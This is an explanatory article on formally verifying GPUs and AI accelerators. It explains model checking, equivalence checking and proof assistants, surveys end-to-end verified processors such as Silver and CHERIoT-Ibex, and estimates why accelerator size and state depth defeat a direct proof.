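# Can GPU and AI accelerator designs be formally verified?

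## What does it mean to prove a chip design correct?

Formal verification of hardware uses mathematical proof to show that a chip design does what its specification requires, for every input and in every state the design can reach. Chip companies have used it on parts of their products since the 1990s. For a few small processors, researchers have built a single proof that extends from a program down to the hardware description. Graphics processing units (GPUs) and other AI accelerators, the highly parallel chips that train and run large AI models, are far bigger, and chip companies have proved only parts of them correct.

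Some of the interest in verifying a whole accelerator comes from AI safety research. Several proposals would replace trust in an AI system with mathematical guarantees, which hold only if the hardware behaves as the proofs assume. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, describe GPUs that can run only code carrying a proof that it meets the GPU's rules. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want verified components down to the microprocessors. Verifying the whole accelerator may not always be necessary. Omohundro argues in *Regulating AGI* that users can accept results from untrusted hardware if each answer comes with a proof, though the hardware that checks the proofs "must still be secure". A small chip might be enough for that checking, but not for enforcing a rule about what the accelerator itself may run. Frontier AI development depends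 on accelerators, as *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) called verification of the complete AI hardware base "currently an ambitious goal". Britain's Safeguarded AI programme now lists processor verification among its example applications, in Ammann's programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026).

### From specification to silicon

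A chip starts as a specification, which consists of documents and often an executable reference model that describe the intended behaviour. The core of a processor's specification is the instruction set architecture (ISA), the behaviour that software may rely on. Engineers then write the register-transfer level (RTL) description, usually in Verilog or SystemVerilog, which determines the value every storage element takes at the next clock tick. A synthesis tool turns the RTL into a netlist, a network of logic gates and flip-flops (one-bit storage elements). Other tools place the gates, route the wires and produce the layout that a factory uses to make the chip. Singhal (2025), in *Formal Verification (FV) in Chip Design*, counts 20 to 50 tools in a typical design flow. Any of them can have bugs, and engineers sometimes patch a netlist by hand late in a project.

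A proof can show that the RTL meets the specification and that the netlist matches the RTL, but it does not cover the manufactured chip. Theorems about gates do not rule out factory defects or memory cells that flip because of activity in neighbouring cells. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues cite attacks that broke formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the underlying hardware.

Engineers still check chips mostly by simulation, running the RTL on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the expected ones. They stop when the tests have exercised an agreed set of code lines, conditions and situations, but the design may still contain bugs, according to *The Process and Proof for Formal Sign-off*. A famous example is the division bug that Thomas Nicely discovered in Intel's Pentium in 1994: the processor calculated 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727 as about 1.33374 instead of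 about 1.33382. The bug cost Intel 475 million dollars, according to Singhal, and led to more investment in formal methods. With these methods, as Wing (2020) writes in *Trustworthy AI*, a property is "proven once and for all over a large domain", whereas testing would have to check each value separately and could never finish.

A proof of correctness requires someone to write down exactly what "correct" means, and it covers only the properties they write down. *A Benes Based NoC Switching Architecture for Mixed Criticality Embedded Systems* (2016), on the design of an on-chip network, observes that stating properties formally can expose faults in the specification as well as in the implementation.

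### A circuit with three flip-flops

One of Singhal's teaching examples is small enough to verify by hand. The circuit has one input, *a*, and three flip-flops. Two of them hold a stage number, *st*, and the third holds a bit, *b*. Reset sets all three to 0. At each tick the circuit follows these rules:

- From stage 00 it moves to 01 if *a* is 0, and otherwise stays.
- From stage 01 it always moves to 10.
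- From stage 10 it returns to 00 if *a* is 1, and otherwise stays.
- Bit *b* becomes 1 if *a* is 1 and *b* was 0. In all other cases it becomes 0.

Three flip-flops allow 2³ = 8 states. The circuit can enter only five of them.

| State (*st*, *b*) | First appears | Next state if *a* = 0 | Next state if *a* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00, 0 | at reset | 01, 0 | 00, 1 |
| 00, 1 | after 1 tick | 01, 0 | 00, 0 |
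| 01, 0 | after 1 tick | 10, 0 | 10, 1 |
| 10, 0 | after 2 ticks | 10, 0 | 00, 1 |
| 10, 1 | after 2 ticks | 10, 0 | 00, 0 |
| 01, 1 | never | – | – |
| 11, 0 | never | – | – |
| 11, 1 | never | – | – |

Only the state (01, 1) violates the property "whenever *st* is 01, *b* is 0". An exhaustive search can prove that the circuit never reaches it. The search starts from the reset state and repeatedly adds every state that one tick can lead to. The first round adds (00, 1) and (01, 0), the second adds (10, 0) and (10, 1), and the third adds nothing, so the set contains every reachable state. Since (01, 1) is not among them, the property holds for input sequences of any length. We can also prove the property without listing states, because the circuit enters stage 01 only from stage 00 and only when *a* is 0, and a 0 on *a* clears *b* at the same tick. This argument avoids visiting every reachable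 state, but finding it takes some insight, which the search does not need.

Suppose an engineer mistypes the rule for *b*, so that it flips at every tick. If *a* is 0 at the first tick, the circuit goes from reset straight to (01, 1), and a search finds this one-tick failure immediately. But if the engineer has also told the tool to assume that *a* is always 1, *st* never leaves 00, the property holds trivially, and the broken circuit passes. Such an assumption is called a constraint. Real blocks need many constraints because their neighbours do not send them arbitrary signals, and a wrong constraint can hide a bug just as a missing property can.

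### Three families of method

Model checking automates the search. The engineer supplies the RTL, the properties and the constraints, and the tool returns one of three answers: the property holds, here is a counterexample (a run of the design that breaks the property), or inconclusive. The third answer is common on large blocks because the number of possible states can double with every added flip-flop. Modern tools seldom list states one at a time. In bounded model checking, the tool copies the circuit's logic once for each tick and passes a formula to a satisfiability (SAT) solver, a program that looks for values of true and false that make a formula true:

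I₀ ∧ C₀ ∧ C₁ ∧ … ∧ Cₖ₋₁ ∧ Zₖ

Here ∧ means "and", I₀ describes the reset states, each C is one copy of the logic, and Zₖ states that the property fails at tick *k*. Values that satisfy the formula are a counterexample. If none exist for any *k* up to some number N, the tool has a bounded proof that the property does not fail within N ticks of reset.

For the three-flip-flop circuit, N = 2 covers every reachable state, so the bounded proof is a full proof. Larger designs have rare situations that arise only many cycles after reset. Singhal describes a unit that hands out 256 tags for memory requests, where it takes 256 cycles to run out of tags. When a tool can't complete a full proof, engineers may simplify the design, or they may estimate a "required proof depth" from the design's delays and known corner cases and accept a bounded proof that reaches it. The estimate is an engineering judgement,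 and if it is too low, the proof can miss a bug just beyond the bound.

Equivalence checking takes two descriptions of a design and returns either a proof that they behave alike or an input on which they differ, though it too can run out of time on hard pairs. Engineers most often use it to compare a netlist with the RTL it came from. In the small circuit, the RTL for *b* is an if-else statement, and a synthesis tool can replace it with a single AND gate fed by *a* and the inverse of *b*. Checking all four combinations of *a* and *b* proves that the two agree. The job is harder when the two descriptions do not store the same things at the same ticks, as when engineers compare RTL with a C program. Nobody has to write properties, which saves a lot of work, but the check does not catch errors in the trusted description, so a netlist that matches faulty RTL will pass with the same faults.

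With a proof assistant, such as HOL4, Rocq or Lean, a person or a program supplies definitions of the design and the specification, a theorem that relates them, and a proof. A small trusted core, called the kernel, checks every step and accepts or rejects the proof. A rejection may mean that the design is wrong or merely that the proof has a gap. But proof assistants can handle statements about designs of any size. *NoC-Out* (Kurze, Farka and Ertel, 2026) presents a library that generates on-chip networks of varying structure, each with a proof that it meets a common specification, so the user has no further verification work to do. A model checker would have to verify each of those networks separately.

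Projects can combine the families. Hickey (2026), in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, had a team of AI agents design a small chip with a processor based on the open RISC-V instruction set. Lean's kernel checks the step from the specification to the design files that the Lean code generates, and SAT-based equivalence checks cover the steps from those files to the netlist. Hickey could not use Lean for the later steps because, as of August 2026, no public tool could translate general Verilog into Lean.

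### Four claims behind the word "verified"

The weakest claim is that some properties hold. An engineer writes that a queue never overflows, or that no two outstanding memory requests share a tag, and a tool proves it. This finds real bugs, but it doesn't show that the block does its job. Yeung, Khurana and colleagues give an example in *Raising the level of Formal Signoff with End-to-End Checking Methodology*. If a fault elsewhere keeps data from ever entering a queue, the proof that it never overflows still succeeds, even though the block is useless.

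A stronger claim is that a block matches its reference model. The engineer writes a simpler version of the block's behaviour and proves that the block's outputs always agree with it. For a load/store unit, which carries out a core's memory accesses, one requirement is that every load returns the value a perfect memory would. Singhal warns that the reference model can take as long to write as the RTL. Yeung and colleagues list warp sequencers, load/store units and cache controllers among the blocks suited to this method. They also say it can replace simulation of the block entirely and prove that every bug has been found. That claim is too strong, because the proof holds only for the given reference model and constraints and, where the tool reached only a bounded result, only to the chosen depth.

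Another kind of proof shows that a processor matches its ISA. The processor's internal organisation, or microarchitecture, may overlap and reorder instructions, so the proof must show that any program still leaves the visible registers and memory as the ISA prescribes. Proofs of the separate blocks are not enough, because the proof must also show that each block's constraints follow from what its neighbours do and that the blocks together execute whole instructions correctly.

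The strongest claim is a single theorem covering a program, its compiler and the processor, which researchers proved for Silver, a small processor. The compiler proof assumes a definition of the machine's instructions and the processor proof establishes that same definition, so the two proofs can't rely on different readings of it. Hickey's chip also has a verified compiler, but the paper makes a separate claim for each link between application and silicon, and these claims differ in strength and in the checker used. In the version submitted for manufacture on August 10, 2026, 288 of the 902 flip-flops came from Lean-checked sources, and AI agents had written the RTL behind the other 614. "Verified from application to silicon" would be a fair headline for that project, but it would mislead a reader who expected a single theorem like Silver's.

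The phrase "end-to-end" also has two meanings. In academic work, an end-to-end verified system has a connected proof from the program's specification down to the hardware description. In industry, an "end-to-end checker" compares the outputs of one block with its inputs, so "input-to-output checker" would be a clearer name. In *Hierarchical Formal Verification and Progress Checking of Network-On-Chip Design*, for example, Roy, Yeung and colleagues at NVIDIA use the phrase for checks on a single switch inside a network. Companies that report end-to-end formal verification usually mean this kind of check.

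### The parts of an accelerator

An accelerator is built from many copies of a few kinds of block. Its compute cores execute the program, each running many threads (parallel strands of the same program). A scheduler in each core chooses which group of threads issues an instruction next. NVIDIA calls such a group a warp, hence the "warp sequencer" above. Tensor cores multiply small matrices and add up the products, which accounts for most of the arithmetic in an AI model. Caches hold copies of recently used data near the cores. An on-chip network carries requests and data between cores, caches and memory. Roy and colleagues describe one that is a grid of nodes whose switches pass packets to each other. At the edge of the chip, controllers turn memory requests into commands for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor.

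These parts pose different problems for a proof. A tensor core's result depends on its operands and very little on earlier events, so the natural method is equivalence checking against a simple arithmetic model. The behavior of schedulers, caches and networks depends on long sequences of events, so the usual method is model checking, which can be inconclusive. Their specifications also require that every request eventually gets a reply, whatever the pattern of traffic. An HBM controller must follow the timing rules of memory chips made by another company, so any proof about it relies on a model of those chips, which are outside the design.

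## What has been proved about the processors verified end to end?

Few projects have tried to build a verified stack, a computer verified from its programs down to its circuits. Lööw (2021), in *Building Verified Hardware and Verified Stacks in HOL*, counts three before his own: the CLI stack of the late 1980s and early 1990s, Verisoft (2003–2010) and DeepSpec (2016–2021). The processors in these stacks are tiny compared with an accelerator, which has hundreds of billions of transistors, but they differ considerably in what they can do and in how close to the gate level their proofs reach.

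### The CLI stack and Verisoft

The CLI stack consisted of a processor, the FM9001, and two compilers, one for a Pascal-like language and one for a Lisp-like language. Its builders described the FM9001 as a netlist in their own hardware language, DUAL-EVAL, and used Nqthm, an early theorem prover, to prove that the netlist carries out the processor's instruction set. They then translated the netlist into the format used by LSI Logic, the chip maker that manufactured the processor.

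Because a physical chip existed, the builders could test it against the formal specification. They ran machine code on it and probed it with a chip tester, and Lööw reports that the chip matched the specification in every test. One test program played the game of Nim. The builders had proved that the program would win whenever a win was possible, and it did so when run on the chip.

The stack could not run much else. *Verified Compilation on a Verified Processor* (Lööw, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) reports that Moore, one of the stack's principal architects, called the compilers' languages "too simple to be of practical use". Programs could not read input or write output, and neither compiler could run on the FM9001 itself.

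Verisoft's processor, the VAMP, is much more complex. It is pipelined, so it works on several instructions at once, each at a different stage, and it can execute them out of order if a later one is ready first. It also has caches and a floating-point unit. Researchers were proving processors with all of these features correct well over a decade ago, so none of the features by itself makes a design impossible to verify.

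The proof stops at a slightly more abstract level than the FM9001's. The first version, which used the proof assistant PVS, verified the design down to a gate-level description. An unverified tool then translated that description into Verilog for a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that users can configure to behave like a given circuit. The later version in Isabelle/HOL also relied on an unverified translator.

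Verisoft's software also had gaps. Its compiler, for a C-like language called C0, performed no optimisations. The team verified the code generator, about 1,500 lines, but not parsing or input/output. They also had no verified way to translate the compiler itself into VAMP machine code, so they could not state a theorem about the compiler running on their processor.

### Silver, from a word count to Verilog

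Lööw and colleagues proved a theorem of that kind for Silver, a 32-bit processor with its own instruction set. They connected Silver to CakeML, a functional programming language whose compiler already had a correctness proof, and did all the work in the proof assistant HOL4. Until then the compiler had produced code for x86, Arm and other existing processors, and its correctness theorem had to assume that those chips behave as modelled. Their simplest example is a program that counts the words in its input.

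The proof centres on the instruction set, which is defined as a function called Next. Next takes the state of the machine (memory, registers, program counter, flags and a log of input and output) and returns the state after one instruction. For example, when an instruction loads a constant, Next puts the constant or its negative into a register and adds 4 to the program counter.

The processor is a second function, which gives the contents of every hardware register one clock tick later. Lööw derived it from the instruction set by hand, in small steps. In the instruction set, for example, almost every instruction has its own copy of the rule that computes the next program counter, whereas the hardware has one circuit that they all share. The hardware also has waiting states that the instruction set lacks, because memory takes time to answer. One instruction therefore takes several ticks,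 and the theorem that connects the two functions has to allow for this:

for every *n* there is an *m* such that H(*m*) ≈ Nextⁿ(*s*)

Here *s* is the starting state, Nextⁿ(*s*) is the state after *n* instructions, and H(*m*) is the state of the hardware function after *m* ticks. The sign ≈ means that the two states agree on everything visible to a program, including all of memory.

A code generator then translates the hardware function into Verilog. Each time it runs, it also produces a proof that the Verilog it has just written behaves like the function it started from:

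for every *m*, V(*m*) ≈ H(*m*)

where V(*m*) is the state of the Verilog design after *m* ticks. This theorem needs a mathematical definition of what Verilog means, which Lööw wrote for a small part of the language: circuits with a single clock, whose processes do not interfere with each other. Putting the two theorems together gives the correctness of the processor:

for every *n* there is an *m* such that V(*m*) ≈ Nextⁿ(*s*)

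The software half of the proof starts from the CakeML source program and works down towards Next. One theorem shows that the source program prints the correct word count and then stops. The compiler's theorem shows that the machine code does what the source program does, except that it may run out of memory and stop early. Together, these theorems show that the machine code counts words correctly, provided that the loader has placed it properly in memory and the system calls for reading and writing work correctly. Lööw and colleagues wrote those system calls in Silver machine code and proved them correct, so the only remaining condition on the software side is that the right bytes are in memory at the start.

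Both halves refer to the same function, Next, and they combine into one theorem about the Verilog. The theorem assumes that memory initially holds the program and at most about 5 megabytes of input, and that the memory and the interrupt connection behave as modelled. Under these assumptions, the circuit eventually halts, stays halted, and has written either the correct word count or, if it ran out of memory, only the beginning of the correct output. The same method gave a theorem for the CakeML compiler running on Silver.

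The team could not join the halves just by substituting one formula into another, because the processor theorem describes the state at the end of each instruction but not at the clock ticks in between. To show that the output stays correct after the program ends, they had to prove separately that the visible state does not change at any later tick.

The work also exposed a mistake in CakeML's published theorem. The theorem's conditions on pointer alignment in memory contradicted each other, so no machine could have met them. The theorem was therefore only vacuously true, just as the faulty three-flip-flop circuit passed its check only because of a bad constraint. Nobody had noticed until someone tried to prove that a real processor satisfies the conditions, which is a good argument for connecting proofs to each other.

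### What Silver's theorem leaves out

The proof ends at the Verilog. Below that point, according to Lööw and colleagues, a user must still trust the Xilinx Vivado software that synthesises the design, the FPGA, the DRAM chip used as memory, and some Verilog that connects the processor to the board. In their laboratory set-up, an Arm processor running Linux also uses an unverified Python script to load the memory and handle the output.

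Lööw later built Lutsig, a synthesis tool that compiles Verilog into a netlist for a class of FPGAs, with a proof that the netlist behaves like the source. As of 2021 it supported too little of Verilog to compile Silver, and he demonstrated it on a small filter circuit. Placement, routing and the final encoding for the FPGA have no such proof, and one would be hard to write because FPGA makers rarely publish the encoding.

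Silver is also very slow. It has no pipeline, so it finishes each instruction before it starts the next. The processor is about 300 lines of Verilog and runs at 40 megahertz. It takes around four hours to compile a one-line program, roughly 5,000 to 7,000 times longer than the two to three seconds a modern Intel processor needs. Lööw considers speed the main limitation of the whole stack.

Silver executes one instruction at a time, which makes it slow but also made it easy to verify. It works much like its own instruction set, so the proof does not have to show that overlapping instructions give the same result as running them in order. Lööw designed and verified the processor by himself, while his co-authors did the software side. The team described the hardware proof as easy, but said the set-up that connects programs to the processor took much more work than they had expected.

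### The lightbulb and its successors

Erbsen, Gruetter and colleagues published *Integration Verification Across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System* in 2021, two years after Silver. They criticised all earlier stacks for making the task too easy by limiting how programs interact with the outside world, using invented instruction sets, and having unrealistic input and output. Their own system switches a lightbulb on and off over a network. Its application, device drivers, compiler and processor form one mathematical object in the proof assistant Coq (now Rocq), with a single proof that the system works as specified. The processor runs the standard RISC-V instruction set and is pipelined, though still in-order.

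Lööw accepts part of the criticism. Silver's programs start with all their input in memory, and he concedes that this may only have moved the complexity into the Python script. But he thinks an invented instruction set matters less than speed and unverified synthesis. Silver's proof does extend to a lower level of the hardware design than the lightbulb's, which stops at the processor's description in Kami, a hardware language inside Coq. Unverified tools convert that description to Bluespec, a high-level hardware language, and then to Verilog. The lightbulb proof also doesn't cover the network card.

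The same group then verified more demanding software, a server that performs cryptography without an operating system (Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues, 2024, *Foundational Integration Verification of a Cryptographic Server*). In *Foundational Integration Verification of Diverse Software and Hardware Components*, Erbsen describes the research as the work of several people over several years. He also proved that, from any point in a run of an Ethernet server that authenticates its users, the record of inputs and outputs will eventually satisfy the specification, which rules out a server that stops responding.

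### A processor designed for use: CHERIoT-Ibex

In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor*, Ploix, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) had to work with an existing design, whereas Silver's designer could choose one that was easy to verify. CHERIoT-Ibex is Microsoft's open-source 32-bit RISC-V processor for embedded devices, with a three-stage pipeline and no cache, branch predictor or virtual memory. It replaces ordinary pointers with capabilities, which are memory addresses with bounds and permissions attached. The security of the whole architecture depends on the rule that a program can narrow a capability but never widen it.

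The team used Cadence's Jasper, a commercial model checker. Their reference model was the processor's instruction set written in Sail, a specification language for instruction sets. An earlier attempt on a related processor had translated the Sail by hand. Instructions on that processor can fail in more than a dozen ways, and specifying them by hand took so much effort that the proof covered only instructions that succeed. Ploix and colleagues instead wrote a compiler from Sail to SystemVerilog, which produced a block of logic that computes the correct result of any instruction.

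The team placed this block beside the processor. When an instruction leaves the execute stage, the block reads the processor's visible state and computes what the instruction should do. That answer stays with the instruction until the processor changes a register or sends a request to memory, when the model checker compares the change or request with the answer. The team proved separately for each type of instruction that the two match.

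Those checks alone could miss a bug that corrupts a register between two instructions, since each check starts from whatever state the processor is in. The team therefore also proved that every instruction starts in the state that the specification gives for the end of the previous one. Finally, they proved that the checks continue indefinitely, assuming that memory replies within 10 cycles. Together, these proofs imply that the processor produces exactly the sequence of memory reads and writes that the specification requires, however long it runs, except that it may invalidate some capabilities that the specification would leave valid.

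All of these proofs hold for any number of cycles. Most use *k*-induction. The tool first checks that a property holds for the first *k* cycles after reset, and then that whenever it has held for *k* cycles in a row, it also holds in the next. The second check often fails because the tool begins from a state that the processor can never reach. An engineer then has to work out why the state is unreachable and prove that as an additional property, called an invariant. The team found almost all of its invariants by hand in this way.

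The processor stores capabilities in compressed form along with a few precomputed bits, and one invariant is that these bits always match the compressed form. This was hard to prove directly with model checkers, so the team split the processor into blocks. They proved for each block that if its inputs and stored capabilities are sound, its outputs and next stored capabilities are sound too. With this split, a form of assume-guarantee reasoning, the whole invariant takes about two minutes to prove. The proofs that link one instruction to the next take seconds or minutes, and the first steps of the proof that the checks never stop take a few minutes.

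The work uncovered around 30 bugs, nearly all in the capability features, and four of them let a program widen its access. In one, the processor checked an access by subtracting its width from the capability's upper bound. With an upper bound of 0 and a width of 4 bytes, the result wrapped around to 2³² − 4, so the processor allowed accesses outside the permitted region. Another occurred when a program jumped to an address outside its bounds and an interrupt arrived before memory responded to the request for the next instruction. The processor then saved the bad address without the usual check. Because the encoding of the bounds depends on the address, the saved capability covered the wrong region.

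The design was new when the work began, and Ploix and colleagues say that ordinary simulation would have found some of the bugs. They also applied the method to the original Ibex, which is in production use and has been tested extensively, and found a bug there too. After one kind of change to the memory protection settings, the processor checked the next instruction against the old settings.

The result is less complete than Silver's theorem. It includes no software, and a user has to trust Jasper and the new Sail compiler. The last steps, from the individual properties to the statement about the whole sequence of memory accesses, are an argument on paper, which assumes without proof that the processor and specification agree at the first check. The team had to modify the Sail specification, and left out debug mode and memory bus errors. They also did not attempt full proofs for the multiplication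 and division instructions, which they expect to need specialised tools. Omitting these proofs would matter far more on an accelerator, where most of the work is multiplication.

### Out-of-order cores in numbers

The largest step since then came in July 2026, when Lee and Kang (2026) verified a RISC-V design in which several out-of-order cores share a memory, in *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor against an In-Order Weak-Memory ISA*. Earlier proofs had covered single out-of-order cores, or several cores that appear to access memory in program order, which fast multicore processors do not do.

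Suppose two memory locations, *x* and *y*, both hold 0. One core writes 1 to *x* and then 1 to *y*. A second core reads *y* and then *x*. It may read the new *y* and the old *x*, because the RISC-V rules let the cores reorder these accesses to different locations. But if both reads go to the same location, the second must never return an older value than the first. A core that has run the second read too early must detect this and discard the result. The proof must show that the cores reorder accesses only where the rules allow it.

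The main theorem is short:

for every *n*, *n* · Core + DMem + IMem ⊑ RISC-V

The theorem is that the RISC-V specification allows whatever *n* cores do when connected to a data memory and an instruction memory. Lee and Kang proved it in two parts. First they showed that one out-of-order core looks from outside like a much simpler core that executes one instruction at a time and delays its writes. Then they connected *n* of the simpler cores to the memories and compared that system with the specification. The difficult reasoning about reordering concerns a single core, so they had to do it only once, however many cores the system has. The theorem also holds for any buffer size. AI agents wrote most of the proof in Rocq.

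The theorem only rules out wrong behaviour, so a processor that stopped finishing instructions would still satisfy it. The memories are idealised and have no caches, though Lee and Kang expect caches to be easy to add from existing work. The cores lack register renaming and start at most one instruction per cycle, whereas fast commercial cores start several. The proof covers a description in a hardware language inside Rocq. The synthesisable version, which Lee and Kang generated from the same source with an unverified translator, passed the official RISC-V tests for the instructions it supports.

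### What CPU makers prove

Commercial cores are far more complicated than any of these, and their makers have settled for less than a full proof. Fox verified a complete Arm design, the ARM6, in a proof assistant, but that is an old core with a three-stage pipeline. For its newer processors, Arm developed ISA-Formal, which checks each instruction from start to finish against Arm's own specification. This method inspired the work on CHERIoT-Ibex. According to Ploix and colleagues, it produced only bounded proofs on Arm's larger cores and did not cover exceptions or the memory management unit. Memory accesses were part of the difficulty, since a single Arm instruction can make up to 16 of them in no particular order. The bounded proofs still find many bugs.

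Intel went further with the execution cluster of the first Core i7, the part of the core that carries out the processor's internal micro-instructions. It made formal verification the main check there and dropped the usual simulation. The project took about twenty person-years. Centaur, a smaller maker of x86 processors, used ACL2, the successor to the CLI stack's prover, Nqthm. It loaded its production Verilog into ACL2 and proved individual units correct, especially those for arithmetic.

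Academic verification of large cores is also partial. Lee and Kang describe a model-checking project on BOOM, an open-source out-of-order RISC-V core. The project proved that the core's load-store queue follows ordering rules under any program, but only for one fixed queue size, and it did not cover the rest of the system.

The processors with the most complete proofs compare as follows.

| Processor | Size | Features | Lowest layer proved | Software in the proof |
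|---|---|---|---|---|
| FM9001 (CLI stack) | One very simple core | No pipeline; manufactured as a chip | Netlist | Programs in two small languages |
| VAMP (Verisoft) | One core | Pipelined, out-of-order, caches, floating point | Gate-level description in PVS | Programs in C0 |
| Silver | One 32-bit core, about 300 lines of Verilog | No pipeline, in-order | Verilog | CakeML programs, including the compiler |
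| Lightbulb controller | One RISC-V core | Pipelined, in-order | Kami description in Coq | Application, drivers and compiler |
| CHERIoT-Ibex | One 32-bit RISC-V core | Three-stage pipeline, in-order, capabilities, no cache | SystemVerilog | None |
| Lee and Kang's multiprocessor | Any number of RISC-V cores | Pipelined, out-of-order, no caches | Hardware description in Rocq | None |

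## How much larger is an accelerator, and why does size defeat a direct proof?

NVIDIA's Blackwell GPU of 2024 has 208 billion transistors, according to Singhal, and a memory bandwidth of 8 terabytes (TB) per second. NVIDIA says its successor, Rubin, has 336 billion transistors and a memory bandwidth of up to 22 TB per second. The MI455X, which AMD launched in July 2026, has 320 billion transistors. Silver, for comparison, takes about 300 lines of Verilog.

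Other companies divide their chips differently. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) describes two Google chips, the TPU 8t for training models and the TPU 8i mainly for running them. The TPU 8i has two large compute cores, which Google calls Tensor Cores. NVIDIA uses that name for a much smaller unit, and each Rubin core contains four of them. Microsoft's *Maia 200* announcement of January 2026 describes another chip for running models. Cerebras' *The Future of AI is Wafer Scale* describes a processor made from a whole silicon wafer, with 900,000 small cores. It has no HBM and relies on its on-chip memory, which ServeTheHome puts at 44 gigabytes (GB).

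| Chip | Transistors | Compute cores | On-chip memory | HBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Rubin | 336 billion | 224 | – | 288 GB, 22 TB/s |
| AMD MI455X | 320 billion | 256 | 192 MB shared cache, plus memory in each core | 432 GB, 23.3 TB/s |
| Google TPU 8t | – | – | 128 MB | 216 GB, 6.5 TB/s |
| Google TPU 8i | – | 2 | 384 MB | 288 GB, 8.6 TB/s |
| Microsoft Maia 200 | over 140 billion | – | 272 MB | 216 GB, 7 TB/s |
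| Cerebras WSE-3 Turbo | 4 trillion | 900,000 | 44 GB | none |

A dash means that the company's description of the chip gives no figure.

### How much of a chip is distinct logic?

The transistor count overstates how much logic would need verifying, because a proof about one core holds for every identical copy and a memory cell only stores a bit. Published figures for the MI455X are enough to estimate roughly how much logic remains after excluding memory and duplicates.

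AMD lists 384 KB of local storage and vector cache in each core, a 64 KB instruction cache, 32 KB of scalar registers and a 16 KB constant cache. The largest item, 512 KB of vector registers, comes from Chips and Cheese's *AMD’s Instinct MI455X* (2026). Each core therefore holds 1,008 KB, and the 256 cores together hold 252 MB. The shared cache brings the total to 444 MB. An ordinary on-chip memory cell uses six transistors to store one bit, so:

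444 × 2²⁰ bytes × 8 bits × 6 transistors ≈ 22 billion transistors

(320 billion − 22 billion) ÷ 256 cores ≈ 1.2 billion transistors per core

Memory is only about 7 percent of the chip, so nearly all of the reduction comes from repetition. AMD's count of 320 billion transistors can't include the HBM stacks, because they hold about 3.5 trillion bits.

The figure of 1.2 billion transistors per core is probably too high, because it includes a share of everything else on the chip: the on-chip network, the HBM controllers, 36 network links and some video decoders. Each core also repeats some of its logic, with four vector units, four scalar units and four matrix units. If a core consisted of four identical quarters, the distinct part would be about 300 million transistors, but some of its logic, such as the unit that moves blocks of data in and out, exists only once per core.

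Several assumptions could be wrong. Registers that several units read at once need larger cells, though even ten transistors per bit would raise the memory's share only to 12 percent. The estimate leaves out error-correction bits, cache tags and small buffers whose sizes AMD does not publish. According to Chips and Cheese, each compute die has 34 cores, two of them disabled. If AMD's count includes the disabled cores, the result falls to about 1.1 billion. AMD also hasn't published how many transistors form flip-flops, how much logic lies outside the cores, or how much of the circuitry is analogue, which RTL does not describe.

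The same calculation gives about 2 million transistors per core for the Cerebras chip. Its 44 GB of memory takes up about 2.1 trillion transistors, more than half the total, and the rest are divided among 900,000 cores. The chip has over twelve times as many transistors as AMD's, but by this measure each core is about 500 times smaller and should be much easier to verify.

### Too many states

Even one MI455X core is far too large for a direct proof. If a tenth of its 1.2 billion transistors form flip-flops, at around 25 transistors each, it has more than four million flip-flops. These alone allow more than 2 to the power of four million possible states, a number with over a million digits. The core's memory adds another 8.3 million bits, each of which doubles the number of states. Memory probably holds most of the state, even though it accounts for a small part of the chip's transistors.

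A program that lists a billion states per second would need about a second for a design with 30 flip-flops and more than 36 years for one with 60. Model checkers can handle far more than 60 because they work with formulas that describe huge sets of states at once, but no known method does this efficiently for every design. Even within a single clock tick, deciding whether some input makes an output 1 is a version of the satisfiability problem, which Stephen Cook showed in 1971 to be NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed answer to this problem quickly, but no known algorithm always finds one quickly.

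The problem gets harder when the design can run for any number of ticks. Aziz, Singhal and Brayton proved in 1993 that it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether a system of interacting state machines can reach a given state. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes. "Complete" means that a fast general method for this problem would give a fast method for every problem in the class, including satisfiability.

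The time taken by Clarke and Emerson's model-checking algorithm can grow exponentially with the length of the Verilog. It is proportional to the size of the state graph, which contains every state and every possible move between states, and a design with *n* flip-flops has up to 2ⁿ states.

These results concern the worst case, and many real designs are easier, as the quick proofs about CHERIoT-Ibex show. But problems of medium difficulty seem to be rare. *EvolveGen* (2026) found that most problems in the 2024 Hardware Model Checking Competition either take less than 100 seconds or remain unsolved after an hour. If a proof has not finished after an hour, a second hour will probably not help much.

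Large memories are especially hard for tools that treat every stored bit separately. *The rIC3 Hardware Model Checker* (2025) presents a tool that performed strongly in the same competition, but the paper lists support for arrays, the natural way to represent a memory, as future work.

### Deep states

A tool may also fail because the interesting states lie too many cycles after reset. In an illustration by Singhal, a search takes two hours to reach 36 cycles and four hours to reach 37. If the time kept doubling with each cycle, reaching 46 cycles would take nearly three months and 56 cycles about 240 years.

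Common structures have states much deeper than that. A queue that accepts one item per cycle needs as many cycles to fill as it has entries. A counter with *n* bits needs 2ⁿ − 1 cycles to reach its highest value, which is 8,191 cycles for 13 bits and 4.3 billion for 32 bits. No tool will reach 4.3 billion cycles one step at a time, but the MI455X, at its top speed of 2.4 gigahertz, runs that many in under two seconds. A bug that appears when such a counter overflows could affect users almost immediately.

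For each property, tools automatically discard the logic that cannot affect it. Engineers call the remaining logic the cone of influence. In the three-flip-flop circuit, for example, the property that *st* is never 11 does not depend on *b*, so a tool can drop *b* and halve the number of states. This helps with properties that depend on only a small part of the design. But the result that a program writes to memory can depend on almost every part of an accelerator, so a tool can discard very little when it checks a property about that result.

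### Copies that interact

Repeating the same core reduces the proof work only if the copies don't affect one another, and in an accelerator they do. If one core has *k* states, two cores have up to *k*² combined states, and 256 cores have up to *k*²⁵⁶. A proof about one core applies to each of the others separately, but it assumes constraints on the core's inputs and doesn't show that the rest of the chip keeps the inputs within those constraints.

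Deadlock is the standard example. Suppose unit A cannot accept new work until unit B takes a message from it, and B cannot take the message until A accepts one from B. Both units then wait forever, even though each behaves as its own specification allows. Yeung and colleagues point to this risk in a GPU block that combines requests to the L2 cache, and warn that full-chip simulation does not exercise such situations enough.

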